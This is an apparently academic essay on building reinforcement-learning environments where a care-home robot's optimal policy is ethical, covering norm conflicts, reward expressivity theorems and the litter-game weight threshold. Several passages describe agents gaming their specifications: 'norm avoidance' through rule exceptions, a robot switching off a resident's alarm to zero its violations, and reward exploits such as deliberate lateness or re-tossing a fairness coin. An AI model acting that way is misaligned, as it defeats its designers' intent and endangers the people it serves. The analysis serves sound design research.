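Most hard cases probably aren't true dilemmas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes conflicts in which neither requirement prevails from conflicts in which one does but the agent can't tell which. The robot should stay with Ada if Ben has dropped his blanket, but go to him if he has stopped breathing. A robot that knows only that an alarm is sounding may seem to face a dilemma, but it can still make the wrong choice. Russell's argument is no excuse for that mistake, and assuming that norms never contradict each other doesn't help the designer prevent it.

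Some dilemmas are also the agent's own fault, as when it makes two promises knowing that they conflict. If Ben rings at eleven every night, an experienced carer would not start walking Ada to bed at 10:59. Comparing the machine with a human only at the moment of choice ignores the earlier decision about when to start, which had a right answer.

### The designer's options in the care home

To compare the options, suppose that Ada falls one time in ten if the robot leaves her, and that one alarm in twenty is an emergency in which a late arrival harms Ben as badly as a fall would harm Ada. Other late arrivals do no harm. Over 100 conflicts, the expected results are:

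| What the robot does | Norm breaches | Ada falls | Ben comes to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always stays with Ada | 100 | 0 | 5 |
| Always goes to Ben | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Goes only in an emergency | 100 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Seats Ada in a chair, then goes in time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Ranking the requirements* gives one of the top two rows. Putting Ada's norm first is better here, but the robot will then finish the walk even when Ben is choking. W. D. Ross argued more generally in 1930 that for most pairs of duties, neither always outweighs the other. A ranking also can't decide between two alarms that sound at once, because the same norm applies to both.

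*Minimising breaches* cannot separate the first three rows, because each has one breach per conflict. If both breaches carry the same penalty at the same time, the policies tie on ethics and the robot's individual objective decides between them. A robot that earns R0 for finishing walks will stay. If the designer instead counts a breach for every minute that Ben waits beyond the first, staying counts as two breaches and the robot goes to him, but who gets hurt has little to do with either result.

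The third row requires an alarm that signals to the robot whether the call is an emergency. With that information, the expected number of people hurt drops from 5 to 0.5 without any change to the norms. But the designer has to let the robot weigh the two breaches by their likely harm, because equal penalties would give it no reason to use the information.

*Handing the choice to a person* works if there is time. Suppose the night nurse takes 90 seconds to reply. The robot stays beside Ada by default while it waits, and Ben's minute runs out before the nurse decides. If the conflict is a true dilemma, the nurse has no better answer either. But she may know that Ben rings about his blanket most nights, and somebody can ask her afterwards to explain her choice.

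People can also decide in advance. Dargasz's reason-following agent has rules such as "if somebody is in the water, rescue them" and "if somebody is on the bridge, don't push them off", with a priority order for cases where it can't follow both. A *moral judge*, which might be a group of stakeholders, corrects the agent after it acts, and the agent updates its rules and priorities. Dargasz suggests that an agent that learns to put rescue first, and so pushes one person off the bridge to save another, is arguably reasoning soundly. That is hard to accept without knowing whether it will also rescue the person it pushed. The learned order applies wherever the same morally relevant facts hold, which makes the agent predictable but also makes the choice of facts very important. If the only fact is "an alarm is sounding", the judge can't teach the robot to treat an alarm about a blanket differently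 from one about a cardiac arrest.

*Duties that apply after a breach*, which philosophers call contrary-to-duty obligations, are duties the robot has once it has failed someone. Ross thought that a person who breaks a trivial promise in order to help somebody in need should make it up to the person they promised, even though breaking the promise was right. For the robot, the duty might be to apologise to Ben and report the delay to the nurse. The formal definition of an ethical policy can already include such duties, because it also covers the states that follow a breach.

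The designer should penalise the robot for omitting the repair instead of praising it for carrying it out. Suppose the robot arrives late, which costs 1, and should report the delay one step later. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a penalty of 1 for not reporting, the totals are:

- no breach: 0
- breach, then report: −1
- breach, no report: −1 − 0.9 = −1.9

That is the right order. If the robot instead earns praise of 1 for apologising at the next step and another 1 for reporting at the step after, being late is worth −1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 0.71. The robot then has an incentive to arrive late on nights when nobody else needs it.

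*Changing the situation* is the option in the last row of the table. With chairs along the corridor, the robot can seat Ada in twenty seconds and still reach Ben within the minute. Marcus's principle calls for this kind of redesign, which here only requires adding chairs.

A second robot would help with simultaneous alarms, though chairs don't. Suppose there are 20 residents, each with an independent 1% chance of ringing in any five-minute period, and each call occupies a robot for that whole period. With one robot, calls conflict when two or more residents ring, which happens in 1.7% of periods, or about 1.6 times in an eight-hour night. With two robots, calls conflict only when three or more residents ring, which happens in 0.1% of periods, or about one night in ten. The home would still need a rule for those nights.

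*Not deploying the robot* leaves the nurse to answer every alarm alone. She might choose better than the robot does, but she would face the same dilemma because she can't be in two rooms at once either. This option is clearly best when the robot would create the conflict, for example if the home bought it in order to dismiss the second nurse.

The designer should start with the chairs and the better alarm, because they remove conflicts or supply the missing information. The remaining conflicts require priorities agreed on beforehand and duties of repair. If the robot would still leave residents worse off than the existing night staff do, the home shouldn't use it.

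### Supervisors that reason about norms

A designer can also put the norms in a separate program that supervises the learner. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes several such *normative supervisors* and builds a new one. These supervisors combine two older approaches, logical reasoning and machine learning. Logical systems work out duties from explicit norms but work poorly in large, uncertain environments. Learning systems can handle those environments, but it is hard to tell whether they have learned to favour one norm over another when norms conflict.

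In Emery Neufeld's norm-guided agent, each state has labels describing the facts, and rules about what those facts count as determine whether the agent has committed a violation. For instance, the labels "60 km/h" and "in town" might together count as speeding. The agent uses this verdict to update its policy, putting compliance ahead of reward. When every available action is a violation, as in the care home, the agent still needs a way to compare violations, because the verdict only indicates whether one occurred.

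The Jiminy architecture addresses that problem more directly. Several stakeholders, such as the user, the manufacturer and the police, give arguments about what the agent may do. The program works out which arguments survive the others' objections, and so which actions to allow. Alcaraz credits it with resolving dilemmas in which no action complies fully, but warns that logical approaches often struggle when the agent cannot avoid breaking the rules. Both claims could be true if Jiminy can settle a conflict between stated preferences but cannot predict which action will lead to more breaches later.

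In Alcaraz's own system, π-NoCCHIO, advisers of this kind supervise a reinforcement learner, which lets the system adapt. Its norms have exceptions, and the exceptions can have exceptions. The philosopher Alan Donagan similarly held that every rule of human morality is absolute but contains tacit conditions. In the care home, the designer might write that the robot must stay with a walking resident unless another resident has an emergency, and that the exception lapses if the nurse is already on her way. With enough such conditions, many apparent dilemmas become cases where only one norm applies. Alcaraz also developed an algorithm that extracts these conditions automatically.

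The exceptions create a new weakness, which Alcaraz calls *norm avoidance*. The agent games the norms, much as in reward hacking, and behaves in ways the designer didn't intend. In Alcaraz's tests, either the agent's own action or an outside event can stop the norm that blocks a goal from applying. Some tests include a fully compliant route to the goal, and others don't.

A robot that learned on its own to reduce conflicts, as Marcus's principle seems to recommend, might do the same. It could avoid the conflict by seating Ada before answering Ben's alarm or by switching the alarm off. Both bring V_N to 0 under the norms as written, so the designer must either add a norm against disabling alarms or keep the switch out of the robot's reach.

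## Testing whether a reward can single out the ethical policy

Once a designer knows that an ethical policy exists, the next step is to test whether any reward makes the agent's best behaviour ethical. A large enough reward can make almost any single policy the best one.

### A bonus that makes one policy best

Take any policy π that depends only on the current state and is *deterministic*, meaning that it always takes the same action in the same state. Let m and M be the lowest and highest values of R0, and let D = M − m be its range. The designer adds a bonus K each time the agent takes the action that π prescribes. In a finite environment with a discount factor γ below 1, π is then the only optimal policy if

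K > D / (1 − γ)

The proof compares following π with departing from it, starting in any state:

1. An agent that follows π from now on earns at least m + K at every step, so its total is at least (m + K)/(1 − γ).
2. An agent that departs from π now misses the bonus and earns at most M at this step. It earns at most M + K at each later step, so its total is at most M + γ(M + K)/(1 − γ).

Following π is therefore better by at least K − D/(1 − γ), which is positive. This holds in every state, so any policy that departs from π does worse from that point on.

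If R0 runs from 0 to 10 and γ = 0.9, the bonus K must be above 100 to work in every environment. An agent that departs from the ethical policy once loses one bonus and can gain at most 10 + 9 + 8.1 + … = 100. Some environments need a bonus that large, such as one where taking a bribe gives a reward of 10 at every step from then on and honesty gives 0. In most environments the agent has less to gain, so a smaller bonus is enough.

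If the designer can replace R0, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a simpler reward of 0 for the prescribed action and −1 for any other. *From Optimal Actions to World Models* (2026) proves that if π is already tied for best under R0, any bonus above zero breaks the tie, because only an agent that follows π collects the bonus at every step.

The converse also holds. For any reward, a finite discounted environment has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In an ethical environment, every optimal policy is ethical-optimal, including this one. So, with no limit on the size of the reward, a designer can create an ethical environment exactly when some ethical-optimal policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state.

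If the designer has written the ethics as RN and RE and an ethical policy exists, this condition always holds. The ethical policies are the ones that are optimal for RN + RE, so they take only actions that are best for that sum in each state. The designer can delete all the other actions and maximise R0 over what remains. This is an ordinary problem with one reward, so it has a solution of the required kind. Any failure must therefore come from moral requirements that cannot be expressed as RN and RE.

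*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a single deterministic policy that no reward singles out when total rewards are compared only from the starting state. The only other policy that always ties with it differs from it in a state that the agent never reaches. The example is not a counterexample under the definition used here, which requires a policy to be optimal from every state, because the bonus then separates the two policies. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) instead excludes the example on the grounds that two policies that always produce the same events should count as equally good.

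A more practical drawback of the bonus is that the designer must already know the right action in every state to assign it, when much of the point of reinforcement learning is for the agent to learn this itself.

### A promise that the state does not record

Suppose Ada, the care-home resident, has dementia. On half of all mornings the robot promises to visit her at three o'clock, and she has always forgotten the promise by then. The robot should visit if it promised to, and otherwise let her sleep. But the state at three o'clock records only the time and where everybody is, so it is the same whether or not the robot promised.

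Under a policy that depends only on this state, the robot must visit with the same probability p every day. It breaks a promise on a fraction 0.5(1 − p) of days and wakes Ada for no reason on a fraction 0.5p. These add up to 0.5, so the robot does the wrong thing on half of all days whatever p is.

Giving the robot a private memory doesn't solve the problem if the reward still depends only on the state and action (a *Markov reward*). Visiting then earns the same reward and has the same consequences whether or not the robot has promised, so if visiting is optimal when it has promised, it is also optimal when it hasn't. No such reward can make keeping the promise the robot's only best policy, so this case does rule out an ethical environment.

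A designer could easily miss this, because a state is usually considered complete if it contains everything needed to predict what happens next. In *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir assume that states are complete in this sense so that they can compute protocols for organisations such as fire departments, and they note that every deterministic world satisfies the assumption. Ada's forgotten promise has no effect on what happens next, so a state without it can still count as complete. Each of their norms applies to one action in one state, so "visit if you promised" cannot be a norm until the state includes the promise.

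Adding the promise to the state fixes this problem. Keeping the promise then becomes a deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, and a large enough bonus makes it the only optimal policy.

A *reward machine* does this in a more organised way. It is a small automaton that tracks relevant events and changes the reward accordingly. Here it needs two conditions, "no promise" and "promise outstanding". Making a promise switches it to the second condition, in which visiting earns a reward, and the visit switches it back. Skalse and Abate list reward machines among the ways to go beyond Markov rewards.

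The robot also has to observe which condition the machine is in. In AJAR, one of the systems Alcaraz builds on, a judging component scores the agent's behaviour against a moral value and combines the score with the reward. If such a component had a record of the promise but the robot didn't, a visit would earn 1 on some days and −1 on others, and the robot would learn that visits are worth 0 on average.

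The more the norm requires the robot to remember, the more states the added memory creates. If each of 20 residents may or may not have an outstanding promise, there are 2²⁰ combinations, which multiplies the number of states by about a million. If the robot may have only one promise outstanding at a time, the number is multiplied by only 21. A designer might reasonably limit the promises for this reason alone.

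### A fair lottery between two patients

Now suppose that Ada and Ben need the same drug equally and there is one dose left. Some people think that the only fair thing to do is to give each of them an even chance. Let r_A be the reward for treating Ada, r_B the reward for treating Ben, and p the probability that the robot treats Ada. Its expected reward is

p·r_A + (1 − p)·r_B = r_B + p(r_A − r_B)

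This is a straight line in p. If r_A is larger, always treating Ada is best, and if r_B is larger, always treating Ben is best. If they are equal, every value of p gives the same total, so an even lottery is optimal, but so is always treating Ada. Skalse and Abate likewise point out that no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the unique best policy.

If the lottery is the only ethical policy, this rules out an ethical environment. But on Zimmerman's view of such conflicts, rewarding either choice would be enough. We cannot settle mathematically which view is right.

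One repair is to add an action that tosses a coin and records the result in the state. The fair policy is then to toss the coin and treat the winner, which is deterministic. Suppose R0 gives 10 for treating Ada and 5 for treating Ben, the designer adds a bonus of 6 for treating the winner, and γ = 0.9. If Ben wins, the robot gets 11 for treating him and 10 for treating Ada, so it treats Ben. Tossing the coin has an expected discounted reward of 0.9 × (0.5 × 16 + 0.5 × 11) = 12.15, which is more than the 10 for treating Ada straight away.

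But if the robot can toss again, it will do so whenever Ben wins, because tossing until Ada wins is worth 13.1 and treating Ben is worth only 11. The lottery then looks fair at every toss, but Ada always gets the drug. A bonus above 17.5 would stop this, but only because the delay would lose the robot too much reward. It is safer to allow one toss per dose and use a coin that the robot can't influence.

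The designer can also change what the agent maximises. In maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, the agent's objective includes a bonus for acting randomly. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a known result that any policy that gives every action some chance is optimal for some reward. If the bonus has weight 1 and the two treatments have equal reward, the robot treats each patient half the time. If the reward for treating Ada is 1 higher, it treats her 73% of the time, so a designer who wants an even split has to cancel any difference in R0 exactly.

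Such an agent also randomises when it shouldn't. If the right action gets 5 more reward than the wrong one and nothing else differs, the agent still takes the wrong one about once in 150 decisions.

*Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a different method, in which the agent faces several equally likely reward functions that each reward a different action. The agent draws several actions from its policy, and each additional success adds less to its score. The paper proves that the optimal policy is then to choose among the rewarded actions with equal probability. For example, if one success in two draws scores 1 and two successes score 1.5, a robot that always picks Ada scores 1.5 half the time, or 0.75 on average, while one that picks with equal probability averages 0.875. But a robot that could take turns would always score 1, so the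 method produces a lottery only because the draws are independent.

Both methods require control over the agent because they change its objective. Changing the environment was supposed to make that control unnecessary. The coin requires only a new action and a little memory.

### Treating two cases alike

Two patients have the same condition. The robot sees one in the morning and the other in the afternoon, and can give each of them drug A or drug B. Both drugs are acceptable, but the patients must get the same one. The policies AA and BB are therefore acceptable, but AB and BA are not.

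No Markov reward makes exactly AA and BB optimal if the state doesn't record what the first patient received. Each policy's total is its morning reward plus its discounted afternoon reward, so

V(AA) + V(BB) = V(AB) + V(BA)

Both sides contain the same four rewards. If AA and BB were both optimal with a total of v, and AB and BA were both worse, the left side would be 2v and the right side less than 2v, which is a contradiction.

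Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this case, in which the agent must choose a different action in each of two states, to prove that some sets of acceptable policies have no exact Markov reward. Their more familiar example is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. They also show that the two-state task stays impossible even if the designer can choose the transition function or the discount factor. Skalse and Abate show that, in general, a reward can make a given set of policies optimal, and no others, only if each state has a fixed list of allowed actions and the set consists of all policies that take only allowed actions.

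Even so, this doesn't block an ethical environment. The designer can pay 1 for giving drug A and nothing for drug B. With γ = 0.9, AA is then the only optimal policy, as the middle column shows:

| Morning and afternoon | Reward of 1 for each A | Reward of 1 for matching the morning |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| AB | 1 | 0 |
| BA | 0.9 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0.9 |

The right-hand column encodes equal treatment exactly, but it requires the state to record the morning's drug.

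Rewarding only AA has three drawbacks. The designer has to check which acceptable policy serves the individual objective better, because if drug B is cheaper and R0 counts the savings, only BB is ethical-optimal. The reward also ranks BB below both forms of unequal treatment, so an agent that hasn't finished learning may prefer AB to BB. Finally, the robot doesn't aim at equality, so if drug A unexpectedly runs out at midday, it will already have given A to the first patient and will have to give B to the second. A designer who foresaw the shortage could reward BB instead.

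### How much the expressivity theorems rule out

Abel and colleagues consider three ways of describing a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of sequences of events. They prove that, for each one, some tasks have no exact Markov reward. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds an exact reward for a task in a given environment or reports that none exists.

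An experiment tested how often exact rewards exist by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no exact reward. The share of sets with an exact reward fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

If either of two deterministic policies would be acceptable, a designer can create an ethical environment by rewarding just one of them. This works for every pair, even when no reward makes exactly those two policies optimal. If policies must be optimal from every state, such a reward can exist only when the two differ in a single state. With four states and three actions, a given policy differs in one state from 8 of the 80 others, so only 10% of pairs have such a reward.

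Abel and colleagues also tested a designed reward on a small grid with a goal and a fire. They wanted the agent to be extremely careful near the fire, steering at right angles to it and relying on random slips to make progress. Q-learning quickly found such a policy under the designed reward. Under the usual reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour. The designed reward had an advantage, since its designers had already decided what the agent should do. Still, the result shows that rewarding good outcomes may not produce as much caution as a designer wants.

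Bowling and colleagues test the *reward hypothesis*, Richard Sutton's claim that any goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. They prove that a Markov reward can represent preferences about what happens exactly when those preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are the standard axioms of rational choice under uncertainty: every pair of options can be compared, the rankings contain no cycles, mixing two options with the same third one in the same proportion doesn't change which is preferred (*independence*), and for any three ranked options, some mixture of the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one (*continuity*). The fifth says that putting the same event before two possible futures may shrink the difference in how much they are valued but may not reverse which is preferred.

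Keeping a promise breaks the fifth axiom, because a promise reverses which is better, visiting Ada or letting her sleep. Equal treatment also breaks it, because the morning's drug determines which drug is better in the afternoon. Someone breaks independence if they think that treating Ada and treating Ben are equally good but that an even lottery between them is better than either.

However, breaking an axiom doesn't by itself rule out an ethical environment. The theorem is about representing all the preferences, whereas an ethical environment only requires the right policies to rank highest. Equal treatment and the promise break the same axiom, but only the promise rules out an ethical environment.

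The first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. The reward for each step is then how much that step increases the utility of the whole history. Bowling and colleagues point out that computing this reward generally requires a complete memory, which even the person designing the reward may not have.

Skalse and Abate also focus mostly on rankings of all policies, because an agent in a complex environment may never find the best one. They consider three kinds of task.

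*Multi-objective tasks.* A single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum of them. Apart from trivial cases, this rules out "ethics first, individual objective second". Suppose a robot fetching bandages gets a reward of 2 for using the public corridor, 10 for taking a shortcut through a resident's bedroom, which breaks a norm, and 0 for standing still. If ethics comes first, standing still ranks above any policy that ever uses the bedroom. But with a penalty of 1,000 for using the bedroom, a robot that does so once in 1,000 trips and otherwise takes the corridor averages about 1.01 per trip, so it ranks above one that stands still. With a larger penalty, the same is true of a robot that uses the bedroom rarely enough. Always taking the corridor is still the best policy under any penalty above 8, so a single reward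 can make ethical behaviour the best policy even though it can't reproduce the full ranking.

*Risk-sensitive tasks.* A designer may prefer a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. If γ is at least 0.5, no Markov reward can replace an agent's total with a risk-averse version of it, because the only changes that keep all possible totals in the same order are rescaling them and adding a constant. The designer can still add a bonus for the safe action in a known state, but this fails if the right choice depends on an earlier chance outcome that the state doesn't record. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses 0 or 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of what it received always gives exactly 1. If the designer subtracts more than 2 from the average for each unit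 of variance, the second policy is better, but the agent can follow it only if the state records what it received.

Modal tasks concern what could happen as well as what does happen, for example "never leave a resident in a room she can't get out of". Skalse and Abate prove that for every modal task and every particular environment, some ordinary reward gives the right ranking. But when a task really depends on how the environment works, no single reward is right in all environments. The designer of one care home can list and penalise the positions that would trap somebody, so an ethical environment is possible, but the designer of the next one will have to make a new list.

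### Constraints instead of rewards

In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent maximises R0 subject to limits on the expected total of one or more other scores. This can express the lottery directly. If treating Ada scores 1, treating Ben scores −1 and the expected total must be 0, the robot has to treat each of them half the time.

Constraints can also express equal treatment without any memory. Suppose giving drug A scores 1 in the morning and −1 in the afternoon, after discounting, and giving drug B scores 0. AA and BB then total 0, while AB totals 1 and BA totals −1, so requiring a total of 0 allows only the acceptable pair, AA and BB. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves more generally that several Markov rewards together can pick out any set of deterministic policies.

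The restriction to deterministic policies matters because a robot that tosses a separate coin for each patient also has an expected total of 0, yet treats the two patients differently half the time. It satisfies the constraint, which applies only to the average, while violating a norm about each pair of patients.

A requirement on an average can also allow all the failures to fall on one person. Suppose the care home requires the robot to answer at least 95% of alarms on time, and its 20 residents ring equally often. The robot can meet this requirement by always being late for Ben and on time for everyone else. The designer can prevent that by setting a separate limit for each resident, which means 20 constraints.

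The designer could also give the agent a separate reward for each patient and have it combine them using a formula other than a weighted sum. If the agent maximises the smaller of Ada's and Ben's chances of getting the drug, an even lottery is its only best policy. But *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) applies the formula to the total rewards the agent actually accumulates. With one dose, the smaller total is 0 whoever gets the drug, so a lottery is no better than always treating Ada. The designer has to decide whether fairness concerns people's chances or what they receive.

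Both approaches need an agent built to handle constraints or several rewards. They may also work poorly with 20 separate limits. Vamplew and colleagues report that most multi-objective algorithms are efficient only for a few objectives, and that most research considers two to four.

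## Computing how large the ethical incentive must be

To pay a bonus for each right action, the designer has to know the right action in every state. A designer who has written the ethics as RN and RE can avoid this by multiplying both rewards by a single number, the ethical weight w, and adding them to the individual reward:

R = R0 + w(RN + RE)

The *ethical embedding problem* is to find a positive weight that makes every optimal policy under R ethical-optimal. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments* proves that such a weight exists in any finite environment where an ethical policy is available.

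### Why some weight is always large enough

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar give the full proof in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Veth denotes the sum V_N + V_E.

1. Pick an ethical-optimal policy π\*, with values V0\* and Veth\*. This step needs the existence condition, because otherwise there may be no such policy to pick. Since π\* reaches the maximum on both norms and praise, no policy has a higher Veth from any state.
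2. Take any deterministic policy ρ that is not ethical. From at least one state s, its Veth is below Veth\*(s). If the two were equal from every state, ρ would also reach both maxima, and so would be ethical.
3. From that state, π\* earns more than ρ under R whenever

   w > [V0_ρ(s) − V0\*(s)] / [Veth\*(s) − Veth_ρ(s)]

The denominator is positive, so the right-hand side is finite, and every larger weight also works.
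4. This step needs a finite environment, which has finitely many deterministic policies, so one of these numbers is the largest. A positive weight above it rules out every unethical deterministic policy.
5. Some deterministic policy is always optimal under R, so that policy must be ethical. All ethical policies have the same Veth, so they differ only in V0, and those with the highest V0 are ethical-optimal.

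The same holds for policies that randomise, because an optimal policy can only mix actions that are each optimal, and after step 5 all of those lead to the same values.

The fraction in step 3 is the individual reward that the agent gains for each unit of ethical value it gives up. The weight has to exceed the highest such rate available to the agent. The rate can be high because the temptation is large or because the ethical reward comes late. Suppose that doing the right thing reduces the agent's individual reward by 1 now and earns an ethical reward of 1 after 20 steps. A weight of 1.23 is enough with a discount factor of 0.99, but the weight must be above 1,250 with the litter game's discount factor of 0.7.

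### The smallest sufficient weight in the litter game

The proof compares π\* with every unethical policy, which is rarely practical because even an environment with 20 states and three actions in each has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. Most of these are not optimal under any weight. The policies that are optimal under some weight form the *convex hull*. If a designer plots every policy as a point, with V0 on one axis and Veth on the other, these policies lie on the outer edge of the set of points.

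In the 2021 version of the litter game, the agent gets 20 for reaching its destination and −1 for every other step. Hitting the other agent costs 10 on RN, and putting the litter in the bin earns 10 on RE. The hull from the starting state has only three policies:

| Policy | V0 | V_N | V_E | Best when w is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical (throws the litter regardless) | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
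| Regimented (never hits anybody, doesn't use the bin) | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | between 0.24 and 0.7 |
| Ethical (uses the bin) | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

The V0 figures match arriving on the fourth, fifth and sixth steps. For example, arriving on the fourth step gives −1 − 0.7 − 0.49 + 0.343 × 20 = 4.67.

At a given weight, each policy's total is V0 + w(V_N + V_E). As w rises, the unethical policy's total falls, the regimented policy's total stays at 2.27 and the ethical policy's total rises:

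| w | Unethical | Regimented | Ethical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.67 | 2.27 | 0.59 |
| 0.24 | 2.27 | 2.27 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | −0.33 | 2.27 | 1.79 |
| 0.7 | −2.33 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| 0.71 | −2.43 | 2.27 | 2.29 |

At a weight of exactly 0.7, the regimented and ethical policies tie, so the environment isn't ethical. Any weight above 0.7 is enough, such as the 0.71 suggested in the paper.

The threshold of 0.7 comes from comparing the two agents' rewards from the fifth step on. The regimented agent arrives on that step and gets 20. The ethical agent puts the litter in the bin, which gets it −1 + 10w, and arrives one step later, which is worth 0.7 × 20 = 14. The ethical agent therefore does better when 13 + 10w > 20, or w > 0.7.

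### The algorithm and its cost

The algorithm computes the hull, picks the policies with the highest and second-highest Veth, and then finds the weight at which their totals are equal. In the litter game, that weight is (2.27 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 0) = 0.7.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that these two policies are enough. Each policy's total is a straight line in w whose slope is its Veth, and every policy on the hull has the highest line for some values of w. As w rises, steeper lines overtake flatter ones, so the ethical policy, which has the steepest line, overtakes the policy with the next steepest line last.

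However, the next most ethical policy must be one on the hull. An agent that uses the bin but wastes one step on the way has values of about (−0.59, 0, 1.68), so its Veth is higher than the regimented agent's. But the ethical policy beats this wasteful policy at every positive weight, so a designer who compared only those two would conclude that even a tiny weight was enough. Comparing the ethical policy only with the unethical one would also give too low a weight, 4.08/12.4 = 0.33, at which the agent stops hitting people but still doesn't use the bin.

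Finding the hull takes nearly all of the computing time. Value iteration, a standard method for problems with one reward, keeps one number for each state and improves it by repeatedly looking one step ahead. Convex Hull Value Iteration, which Barrett and Narayanan published in 2008, instead keeps a set of value vectors for each state. After each look ahead, it discards the vectors that no weight would make best. This takes on the order of n log n times as long as ordinary value iteration, where n is the number of policies on the hull. The slowdown is trivial for three policies but roughly 10,000-fold for 1,000. The theorem shows that norms and praise can share one weight, so the algorithm needs only the part of the hull that such weights can reach.

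If the designer cares about only one starting state, there is a way to find the threshold without computing the hull:

1. Find the ethical-optimal values by maximising R0 using only the actions that are best for RN + RE.
2. Solve the ordinary problem with w = 0. In the litter game, the best policy is the unethical one, which ties with the ethical one at w = 0.33.
3. Solve again at 0.33. The best policy is now the regimented one, which ties with the ethical one at 0.7.
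4. Solve again at 0.7. Nothing beats the ethical policy, so 0.7 is the threshold.

Each round finds a policy on the hull with a higher Veth than the one before, so the process must end.

Both methods need the transition function, and both find the ethical-optimal policy while computing the weight. The designer then already has the behaviour that the agent is supposed to learn, and could program it in directly. The weight is still useful if the agent belongs to somebody else and responds to the added reward. It is also useful if the designer calculates it in a simplified model and trains the agent in the full environment, but then the theorem guarantees the behaviour only in the model.

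### Whether to use the smallest weight

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues look for the smallest sufficient weight because they want to interfere as little as possible with the agent's learning, an aim Dargasz also mentions in her account of the method. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer a small weight, since every weight above the threshold leads to the same optimal policies.

A weight just above the threshold can also fail if R0 is slightly wrong. At 0.71, the ethical policy in the litter game is ahead by only 0.02. If reaching the destination were worth 20.4 to the agent instead of 20, the reward for using the bin would have to exceed 0.3 × 20.4 + 1 = 7.12. A weight of 0.71 gives only 7.1, so the agent would stop using the bin. A weight of 1 would work for any destination reward below 30. Unless the designer has to pay for the incentive, it makes sense to leave a margin at least as large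 as the uncertainty about R0.

The threshold can also differ between states. The definition of an ethical environment covers all of them, but the worked example calculates the weight only from the start. Suppose that in some other state the agent could arrive on its next step, or else put the litter in the bin on its second step and arrive on its third. Arriving at once gets it 20, while the detour gets it

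−1 + 0.7(−1 + 10w) + 0.49 × 20 = 8.1 + 7w

The detour is better only if w is above 1.7. An agent with a weight of 0.71 would behave ethically from the start state but not if it were placed in that other state. The designer should set w above the highest threshold among the states that the agent might start in or reach by accident.

### Why rescaling the rewards rescales the weight

The values of w, RN and RE affect the agent's choices only through the products w·RN and w·RE. If the designer gives 1 instead of 10 for using the bin, and takes away 1 instead of 10 for hitting somebody, the weight has to be ten times as large to have the same effect, so the switches come at weights of 2.4 and 7. Scaling up R0 also raises the thresholds, so if R0 counts money in cents instead of euros, every threshold becomes 100 times as large.

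An agent with a weight of 7 in one version of the game can behave exactly like an agent with a weight of 0.7 in another. The weight therefore doesn't measure how much an agent "cares" about ethics, and a designer can't take a weight that worked in one environment and reuse it elsewhere.

Scaling only one of the ethical rewards changes only the weight at which the agent adopts the corresponding behaviour. If using the bin earns 1 but hitting somebody still costs 10, the agent stops hitting people at a weight of 0.24, as before, but doesn't use the bin until the weight is above 7. An agent with a weight of 1 would therefore avoid hitting people but not use the bin.

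### When the agent has infinitely many choices

Step 4 of the proof picks the largest of finitely many thresholds. With infinitely many policies, there may be no largest one.

Even a finite environment has infinitely many policies that randomise, and some of them are only slightly unethical. The litter game shows why these policies don't require a larger ethical weight. An agent that skips the bin in one episode out of 1,000 loses 0.0024 of V_E and gains 0.00168 of V0. The ratio is still 0.7, so the same weight deters it. In the version of the game that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use, the other agent stands still at the start half the time, and the regimented agent's values are (1.43, 0, 1.2), halfway between the regimented and ethical values in the table above. The threshold is again (1.43 − 0.59)/(2.4 − 1.2) = 0.7.

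The theorem fails if the gain shrinks more slowly than the breach. Suppose a care-home robot can exceed the corridor speed limit by any amount x between 0 and 1. Speeding gains it √x in individual reward, and RN is −x. An ethical policy exists, because the robot can choose x = 0. With an ethical weight of w, its total is

√x − wx

The derivative, 1/(2√x) − w, is zero at x = 1/(4w²). The robot's best choice is this value of x if the weight w is at least ½, and full speed if w is smaller.

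| w | Best x | Total at the best x | Total at x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.0025 | 0.025 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 0 |

The robot speeds less as the weight rises, but it always speeds a little. The ratio of gain to breach is √x/x = 1/√x, which grows without limit as x approaches 0, so no finite weight exceeds it for every x. If the gain were x instead of √x, the ratio would always be 1 and any weight above 1 would work.

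Making the choice finite restores the theorem for every step size, but the result is not always useful because the required weight depends on how finely the designer divides up the speeds. If the robot can only change its speed in steps of 0.01, the smallest possible breach gains 0.1, so the weight must be above 10. With steps of 0.0001, the weight must be above 100.

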